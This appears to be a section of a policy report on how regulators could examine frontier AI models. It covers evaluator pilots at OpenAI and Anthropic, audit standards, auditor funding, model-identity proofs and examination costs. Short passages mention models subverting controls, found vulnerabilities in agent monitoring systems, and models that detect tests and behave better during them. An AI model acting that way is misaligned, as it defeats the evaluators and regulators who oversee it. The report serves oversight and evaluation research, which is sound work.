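- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the models' reasoning would give this away.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.
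- Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses internally to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire is analysing models' internals to monitor training and find faults.

Goodfire's task comes closest to examining the weights, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Under Article 3, the Commission would have to consider such a contract before appointing Goodfire to examine any model.

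Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. The table compares them with the two arrangements at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Less than METR's | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
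| Who pays | METR's donors | Anthropic | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction and publication | METR publishes its conclusions, and Anthropic can redact confidential information but not veto a report | More limited rights than METR's | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's program gives less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors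 can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

None of these arrangements is accreditation, because the developer chooses the evaluator, agrees the terms and can end the arrangement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes how OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles it wants assessors to follow, including one principle that gives it time to fix problems before publication. An accredited body would work to criteria that the developer had not written.

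Transluce's pilot has the most features of a formal scheme. OpenAI checks the evaluators for security problems and conflicts of interest, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can appeal to it against restrictions. If the committee were a regulator, the arrangement would closely resemble an official appointment. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is less formal but would be more useful to a regulator, because METR has deeper access.

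Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR had not intended to present itself as an auditor or as a provider of meaningful oversight.

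### What evaluators can publish

METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

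On the same day, METR published a broader study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but readers could not check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

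In its pilot with four developers earlier in the year, METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it had noted. Deeper access may make heavy redaction more likely, because the evaluator sees more information that competitors would want. An accredited body would give the regulator the full report, so the regulator could check the evidence that the public could not see.

Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee's tip can therefore guide the investigation even if it never appears in the report.

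Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out. Whichever account is right, a legal right to interview staff without the developer's approval would strengthen an official examiner's position.

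### Four levels of assurance

A regulator that receives a report from an outside body needs to know how far to rely on it. The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade this:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses one system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
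| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this measure, Transluce's pilot is probably at AAL-1, since it concerns one set of tests that OpenAI selected. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. Neither could rule out that the developer was hiding something important. No audit available today could determine whether a developer was being deceptive, so a regulator that suspected deception would need its own legal powers.

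Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. If an auditor has assessed a model's safeguards and the developer then trains the model further, the finding should lapse automatically. They suggest deep periodic reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

One proposal for supervising the auditors includes an accreditation program with several tiers and specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the accountants who audit listed companies. The AI equivalent would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties,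 and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI (the institute that tested a Gemini model in an enclave) helped write the paper, and all four organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. The paper also calls for safeguards that would restrict these organisations, including an urgent search for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

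### Paying auditors from a central pool

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories, which they divided at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

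- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

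The experiment made all four changes at once, so it does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are harder to copy in AI. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and get a comparable number, while two competent teams might disagree about whether a model is deceptive. A regulator could still have a second team repeat the more mechanical parts of an examination, such as running the same prompts or retraining a probe on the same activations.

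An AI regulator could use a levy on all large developers to pay auditors, which would be close to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer. Random assignment depends on having enough auditors to choose from. If only three can do the work and two have recent contracts with the developer, only one is left to assign.

### Breast implants that inspectors never tested

Authorising a third party to carry out inspections does not guarantee that it will inspect thoroughly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with the approval of TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that a government had authorised to assess medical devices as a "notified body". PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid for its services.

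For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted ordering staff to hide the industrial silicone from the inspectors. The French regulator discovered the fraud during its own inspection in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

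The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records. It had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, but TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. EU law has since changed to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

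An AI developer could prepare for an announced examination in much the same way, by choosing which records and which version of the model to show. Articles 3 and 4 do not address this. If the Commission wants its experts to request additional records or repeat a test at short notice, it should say so in the decision ordering access, because examiners with no clear duty to look for deception might not look for it.

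### Whether public bodies should do the deepest work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue that private auditors should not do the most sensitive examinations alone. They compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, claims were hard to verify, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

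They derive three steps from this pattern. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are serious or poorly understood, a public body or an auditor it appoints should conduct it. The second is to ask who can supply the necessary staff efficiently, because a public body cannot inspect thousands of products itself. The third is to choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

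Stein and colleagues rate grey-box and white-box examinations of advanced AI as critical because they are expensive, lack standard methods and may reveal how to misuse a model. There are also few leading developers, so the number of examinations should be manageable. They therefore want public bodies to take part directly in these examinations, and would leave audits of company governance, most security audits and standard black-box tests to private auditors under public supervision.

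The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well the audits work. An industry may have public inspectors for political or historical reasons, so the pattern does not prove that AI needs them. Incentives are a stronger argument for public involvement, because auditors chosen by the company they audit may be lenient in the hope of being chosen again, as in Gujarat.

The usual reply is that governments are too slow and lack the expertise. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, and up to a dozen auditors to investigate a single threat. At a dozen auditors per threat, the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit could investigate three threats at a time if they did nothing else. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue against relying entirely on governments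 for technical skill and speed.

Small outside teams can work fast. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. But both developers had invited them in. An outside body that had to wait for procurement and security clearance, and resolve a dispute over access, might be no faster than a regulator.

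Outside expertise is also scarce, and much of it belongs to a few organisations. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about two leading developers. A regulator without its own experts will struggle to notice such a mistake or to judge whether a developer's objection to a finding is sound. Public bodies can build this expertise. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, according to Stein and colleagues, and in several industries public inspectors learned enough from direct access to write standards that private auditors could later apply.

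For now, Stein and colleagues suggest mixed teams of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The first two groups fit Articles 3 and 4 well, since the Commission can appoint outside specialists to work beside its own staff. Including the developer's staff would speed up the work but also show them the test questions, so they should help with the tools and documentation and leave before testing starts.

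## Checking that the examined model is the one in use

In all three arrangements, the developer supplies the model, and the examiner has to rely on the developer's assurance that customers use the same one. A developer could present an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), a stricter safety filter, a more cautious system prompt (hidden instructions that precede the user's text) or a cleaned-up dataset. Britain's Huawei centre had the same difficulty matching source code to the products in use.

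The examined model may differ from the one in use for honest reasons, since developers update their models often and may store the weights at lower precision to save money. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves.

### A signed declaration

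The weakest remedy is a signed statement that the examined model and the one in use are identical. The statement should name the checkpoint, weight precision, filters, system prompt and date, because "the same model" could also describe cheaper variants. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists some of these, including ones with fewer active components, a shorter context or a smaller reasoning budget.

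Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A regulator can rely more on a signed statement than a customer can. An employee who knows the statement is false may report it, and the European Commission can fine a developer that gives false or misleading answers to a formal request, though only if someone discovers that they are false.

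### A commitment to the weights

A developer can state more precisely which model is in use by publishing a hash of the weights before the examination. This commits the developer to one file, because any other file would have a different hash.

Suppose a model has four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. A toy hash starts at zero and takes each weight in turn, multiplying the running total by 31, adding the weight and keeping the remainder after division by 1,009. The totals are 12, 379, 680 and 905, so the hash is 905. If the second weight changes from 7 to 8, the hash becomes 857.

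The toy version is easy to cheat because the weights 12, 7, 31 and −26 also give 905. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce a number with 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. Hashing a 744-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes about 12 minutes, so an examiner on site could do it before starting work.

The hash does not reveal the weights, but someone could guess a short system prompt and check the guess against the prompt's hash. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing it.

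The commitment has to cover more than the weights. Song's design includes the number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word, but a safety filter that is a separate model needs its own commitment. A developer that runs the same model at two levels of precision has two files and two hashes. Each update produces a new hash, which the regulator could take as a sign that its findings may no longer apply.

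A matching hash shows that the examiner has the file the developer committed to, but not that the service the public uses runs that file.

### Comparing answers with the public service

The examiner can test the public service by comparing its answers with those of the examined model. The comparison has to be statistical because language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same model can give different replies to the same prompt.

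*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method. For each prompt, the examiner takes one reply from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, then scores them all and notes where the service's reply ranks. With 99 replies from the trusted copy, the service's reply can rank anywhere from 1 to 100. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely, and the ranks spread evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the service differs from the trusted copy in some way.

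Researchers developed this test for models with public weights, where the auditor has its own reference copy. In an official examination, the model under review can serve as the reference, but it also runs on the developer's machines. The comparison can show that the examined model and the one in use, both supplied by the developer, are alike, and a commitment helps to establish which model they are.

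A service that runs the examined model can also fail a test of its returned text. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another such test, warns that comparing a service with a single reference setup confuses legitimate differences in deployment with substitution of another model. A regulator can reduce this problem by ordering the developer to run the examined model with the same precision, filters and system prompt as the public service.

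Dishonest developers can avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions, or randomly mix replies from the genuine model and a substitute. If the substitute answers 2% of requests, an examiner who sends 500 prompts gets about ten of its replies among 490 genuine ones.

To compare the examined model with the one in use, the examiner should send prompts through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot link to the regulator. The developer can read these prompts, so the examiner will want to leave out its most sensitive questions. But a comparison based on harmless prompts would miss a developer that uses a different model only for dangerous requests.

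### Proving that a model produced a reply

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If she couldn't see a difference, she would be right half the time, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. Ben ends up convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

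For a language model, the developer proves that the committed weights turned a given prompt into a given reply. The developer's computer records every intermediate result of the calculation, encodes the record so that one false number would change much of the encoded version, and commits to that version with hashes. The hashes determine which positions the developer must disclose, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones. Random numbers mixed into the record keep the disclosed positions from revealing the weights. The examiner can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

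Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an early auditing system of this kind, called ZKAudit. It has two steps:

1. The developer commits to a dataset and trains the model, then publishes a commitment to the final weights and proofs that training on that dataset produced them.
2. The auditor chooses a question about the data or weights. The developer computes the answer privately and publishes it with a proof that it used the committed files.

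An auditor could ask, for example, whether any training image closely resembles a copyright holder's work. The auditor would learn the answer and the model's architecture, but not the weights or the data. Revealing the architecture would be a serious drawback for leading developers.

The models were small, including a simple recommender system and versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters at full size. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

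| What Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training an image classifier to within 1% of ordinary accuracy | From $282 |
| A copyright check on about 1,000 training images | $108 |
| How a recommender ranked a chosen item, to within 1% | $10.59 |
| The effect of changing a recommender's inputs, which required training it twice | $8,456 |

### How far proofs had scaled by late 2026

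In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated proofs of inference as needing research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) had reduced the work by proving only a sample of a model's layers, and handled a model with 70 billion parameters in a single run.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a free prototype that Anthropic developed with academic and industry collaborators. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Pogorelec, a single H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof took about 17 seconds. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that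 just one proof of this model existed before FlashProve, and that covering 1,000 tokens with it required 14.3 hours.

A proof still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. A regulator could collect replies through ordinary accounts and demand proofs for only a random selection, so the developer would not know in advance which replies it had to prove. Even at 94 times the chip time, proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the developer's computing.

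If a substitute model wrote 1% of replies and every one of them failed its proof, checking proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. FlashProve cannot yet support that test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, explains that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after at most 1,024 earlier tokens. A substitute would often choose the same token and pass.

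Replies from the genuine model can also fail, because FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. The two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the public service ran the floating-point version, 300 proofs would produce roughly 20 to 28 failures even with the genuine model, enough to hide three replies that came from a substitute. The developer could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers. FlashProve can also check every token in a reply, but by a looser standard.

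Two other systems make different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic and collaborators | Solberg, at MoonMath.ai | Song, an independent researcher |
| Model and speed | 400 billion parameters, 110 tokens a second | 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 0.6 billion parameters, one proof in about 7.5 minutes |
| What it checks | One token by default | Every token, including random choices | Random samples of the calculation and of the tokens |
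| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | The service's own floating-point arithmetic |
| Secrecy of the weights | Protected | Not protected | Intended, but part of the mathematical argument is unfinished |

Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs without zero-knowledge protection would leak a closed model's weights. A regulator might need only a few hundred, but each would reveal something about the model.

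Song's system fits existing services best, because developers would not have to change how they run their models. But it has to tolerate some rounding errors, and its default settings would accept a reply even if the developer had skipped almost half the calculation or substituted almost half the tokens. Reducing that allowance to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The default would still detect a developer that sent the whole request to a cheaper model.

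Developers have their own reasons to adopt such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the proofs can protect a service from tampering by insiders.

### What the model was trained on

Proofs of inference do not show which data a developer used to train a model, as *ZKPROV* (2025) points out. Showing an examiner a dataset does not establish this either, because weights contain no list of the documents that shaped them. A developer could remove pirated books from the copy it shows, or leave out the data from a later stage of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data as an unsolved problem.

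Models tend to predict text they have trained on better than similar text they have not. An examiner can therefore partly check whether a model was trained on a given dataset by comparing its loss on documents from the dataset with its loss on comparable new ones. The same test can reveal a document missing from the dataset, but only if the examiner thinks to test that document, so it cannot show that the dataset is complete.

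Replaying part of the training gives stronger evidence. The examiner picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, resumes training from the earlier one on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. This suits an on-premises review because the data and weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer must have kept the checkpoints and the exact order of the data, and small rounding differences between runs can prevent an exact match.

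ZKAudit goes further by proving every step, but its proof is still valid if someone has poisoned the dataset, for instance by planting harmful conversations in it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) relies on a similar commitment and does not cover providers that forge the committed dataset. A developer could, for example, have another model paraphrase pirated books and then commit to the paraphrases. The proof would be correct, and a search for the original text would find nothing.

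Proving every step of a leading model's training is far too expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

Under one proposal, the developer would commit to the dataset, architecture and starting weights before training begins. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device under the auditor's control would record hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor would then demand proofs of randomly chosen steps. Without the device, a developer could invent a consistent record of training that never took place.

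Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs themselves, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has tested the full design. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only part of their weights for each token. It also can't help with existing models, because the commitments must predate the model.

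### Which remedy works where

| Remedy | On-premises review | API or controlled workspace | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash of the weights | The examiner can compute it, but on the developer's machine | The examiner has to trust the hash that the server reports | The enclave can compute it, and attestation shows that the right program did so |
| Comparison with the public service | Yes, if the examiner can take replies or scores out | Yes | Yes, if the agreed program releases replies or scores |
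| Proof of a public reply | Yes, once the technology is ready | Same | Same |
| Replay of training | Yes | Possible in a workspace with enough computing power | Possible in principle, but expensive |

An accredited third party can use whichever checks its place of work allows. It could also repeat the statistical comparison throughout the year to help catch a developer that changes the model after the examination. The developer should still address its declaration to the regulator, since a false statement to a private body may carry only a contractual penalty.

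The strongest check available now combines computing the hash inside an enclave with comparing the examined model to the public service through anonymous accounts. It might still miss a substitute model that answers only a few requests. Deeper access could help, since Goyal and colleagues detected swapped responses in small classifiers only when they had access to more than the final prediction. None of these measures would reveal a more dangerous model that the developer uses internally and has never declared.

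These checks would also miss a model that detects a test and behaves better during it. Its weights are the same in the examination and in public use, so the hash would match, and a proof would correctly confirm that the committed model wrote each reply. Comparing answers would fail too if the examiner sent the same artificial prompts to the examined model and the public service. Prompts based on real customers' conversations would be harder for the model to identify as a test, but the examiner would need lawful access to those conversations and would have to protect any personal data in them.

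## Costs, and which arrangement suits which examination

A regulator pays for only part of an examination it orders. The developer has to provide staff and machines, and a delay can cost the developer or the public more than all the other costs combined.

| Cost | What it covers | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Salaries or fees, and travel | The regulator; in voluntary examinations, the evaluator's donors or the developer |
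| Vetting | Checks on security and conflicts of interest | The regulator or accreditor, plus the developer for its own checks |
| Engineering | Adapting test code, building an interface, reviewing enclave software | The developer for its systems, the examiner for the tests |
| Computing | Chips to run the model | The developer if it hosts the model; in an enclave, whoever launches it |
| The developer's time | Lawyers, supervisors and people who check what leaves | The developer |
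| Delay | A later product launch, or longer public exposure to a dangerous model | The developer or the public |

Vetting and engineering are cheaper the second time, because a regulator can reuse cleared examiners and approved code. The effect of delay depends on whether the model is already on sale. If a developer expects a new product to earn $10 million a week, delaying its launch by two weeks postpones $20 million of revenue, more than 100 times the cost of the examination budgeted below. The EU AI Act does not make developers wait for an evaluation before they release a model, so such delays arise mainly in voluntary tests before launch. When the Commission examines a model already in use, a slow examination leaves the public exposed for longer to any risks the model poses.

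### What public bodies spend

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, plans to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Inflation will reduce what that flat yearly amount can buy.

In the United States, a letter to congressional appropriators published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives CAISI's current budget as $11.0 million and proposes $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The same proposal would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

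The European Commission buys some of its expertise from outside. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), the AI Office invited bids in July 2025 and closed bidding on 25 August. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value at €9,080,000 in six lots. Five lots each cover a type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

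A consortium led by FAR.AI won that lot. One member, SecureBio, will develop tests for biological threats and had already won a contract for similar work from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). Sharing a supplier helps the two governments compare results, but a flaw in the supplier's methods could affect both.

The CBRN lot covers workshops and new tests as well as monitoring, so its price is not the cost of a single examination. But the price suggests that designing a good test of dangerous abilities costs far more than running it once.

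Salaries in another high-risk field give a rough guide to what examiners cost. Stein and colleagues use a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear-plant cybersecurity analyst, whose skills they rate as only moderately specialised. Examiners who can study the internals of a leading AI model probably cost more.

### One examination, costed three ways

Suppose a regulator wants to search a large closed model for hidden behaviour by reading and changing its activations. It could send its own staff to the developer, give them a login to a controlled workspace, or have them work through an enclave. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

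- The model has 744 billion parameters, like GLM-5.1, and the examiners need eight H200 chips for one week. Eight H100s would have too little memory.
- Each chip costs $4.61 an hour, the median on-demand price for November 2026 given by Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.
- Four examiners work for 20 business days.
- Everyone involved costs $1,100 a day. This is twice the $122,000 salary, to cover taxes, pensions and offices, spread over 220 working days.
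- Travel and lodging cost $300 per person per day.
- The days for vetting, preparation and supervision are illustrative guesses.

Eight chips running for a week use 8 × 7 × 24 = 1,344 GPU-hours. Reading activations in an enclave adds 33% to 38% overhead, which raises the total to roughly 1,790 to 1,855 GPU-hours.

| | On premises | Controlled workspace | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 80 days, $88,000 | 80 days, $88,000 | 80 days, $88,000 |
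| Vetting | 8 days, $8,800 | 8 days, $8,800 | 8 days, $8,800 |
| Preparing code, machines and agreements | 15 days, $16,500 | 20 days, $22,000 | 60 days, $66,000 |
| Supervision and checks on results | 30 days, $33,000 | 20 days, $22,000 | 5 days, $5,500 |
| Travel | $24,000 | None | None |
| Chips | $6,200 | $6,200 | $8,200 to $8,600 |
| Total | $176,500 | $147,000 | About $176,700 |

The examiners' time is the largest cost in all three columns, and the chips account for less than 5% of each total. For an on-premises review, the regulator would pay about $120,800 and the developer about $55,700, if the developer supplies the chips and prepares the machines.

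The cost ranking is less certain than the finding that staff costs dominate. The enclave is expensive here because both sides have to review unfamiliar code. If they could reuse approved code and cut preparation from 60 days to 20, the enclave's total cost would fall to about $132,700, making it the cheapest of the three.

Sarı lists H200 chips at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. Even at the highest price and the highest overhead, the enclave's chips would cost about $25,600, less than a third of the examiners' pay. Advertised prices may also be higher than what renters actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals of the older H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53, though the two figures come from different samples.

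Estimates of the enclave overhead vary too. Trask and colleagues estimate under 5% for their system. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that a single H100 processed 17.7% fewer tokens a second with one model and 21.1% fewer with another, so the same job would take about 22% or 27% longer. Both estimates are for ordinary inference, without the tool that reads activations. The variation hardly matters for this budget, because the difference between 5% and 38% is about $2,000, less than the cost of two days of one person's time.

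Finding available chips may be harder than paying for them. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the newer B200. A regulator that expects urgent cases should reserve capacity in advance.

Computing becomes a large cost when the examiners fine-tune the whole model or use AI to read its records. As a rule of thumb, full fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. This model would need about 12 terabytes, or 11 machines with eight H200s each, which would cost about $68,000 to rent for a week. METR's investigators used $400,000 of AI credits at OpenAI, which would pay for two of the examinations costed here.

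Suppose an accredited third party charges 50% more than the regulator's own staff would cost, to cover its management, insurance and idle time, and the regulator spends ten days supervising it. The examination then costs about $55,000 more, wherever it takes place. But the regulator no longer has to employ four specialists all year, at about $976,000. Fees and supervision come to $143,000 per examination, so outside examiners are cheaper for up to six examinations a year, and a permanent team is cheaper for seven or more. A team of four could manage 11 a year at this pace.

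### The arrangements compared

The access levels in this table run from AL1 (outputs) to AL3 (all internals).

| Arrangement | Depth | Security | Cost in the example | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises review | Up to AL3, and the easiest access to training data, records and staff | Weights stay behind existing defences, but the developer can read the tests | $176,500, with the most supervision and travel | The examiner trusts the developer's machines and records; the developer trusts visitors with what they learn |
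| Remote access through an API or workspace | AL1 or AL2 with most fixed menus, up to AL3 in a workspace | A stolen login can reach the model, and the developer can read the tests | $147,000 | The examiner trusts the developer not to study the tests or alter replies; the developer trusts the examiner's office and logins |
| Remote access through an enclave | AL1 in the pilots with a closed model; activations in a trial with an open one | Hides tests and weights, but someone with the machine may be able to attack it | $176,700, or less with reusable code | Both sides trust the chip maker and whoever holds the machine |
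| Accredited third party | Depends on where it works | Adds another organisation's staff and computers | About $55,000 more than the regulator's own staff | The regulator trusts its skill and independence; the developer trusts it to keep secrets from competitors |

### A confidential benchmark

An enclave is the best choice when the examiner has a fixed set of secret questions and needs only the model's replies. Leaked questions can make such a test misleading. Trask and colleagues cite Schaeffer and others (2026), who found that test questions in the training data inflate a model's score, and more so for larger models. Secrecy also helps an honest developer, because nobody can attribute a good result to leaked questions.

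If questions are cheap to replace, it is sensible for the regulator to write new ones each time and send them through an ordinary API under a contract that forbids logging. But if the questions took specialists months to write, or would be dangerous if they leaked, it is reasonable to spend the $66,000 on preparation in the example so that the regulator can use them again.

An enclave does not prevent every kind of cheating. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and others (2025), who reported that one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score. The regulator should therefore name the version it wants to test and allow one attempt.

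### A search for hidden behaviour

Examiners who don't know in advance what they are looking for need to move quickly between prompts, activations, fine-tuning and training data, so they should work on site after a first round of remote queries. An export limit would slow them down less on site, because they can look at large results in the room and take out only a summary.

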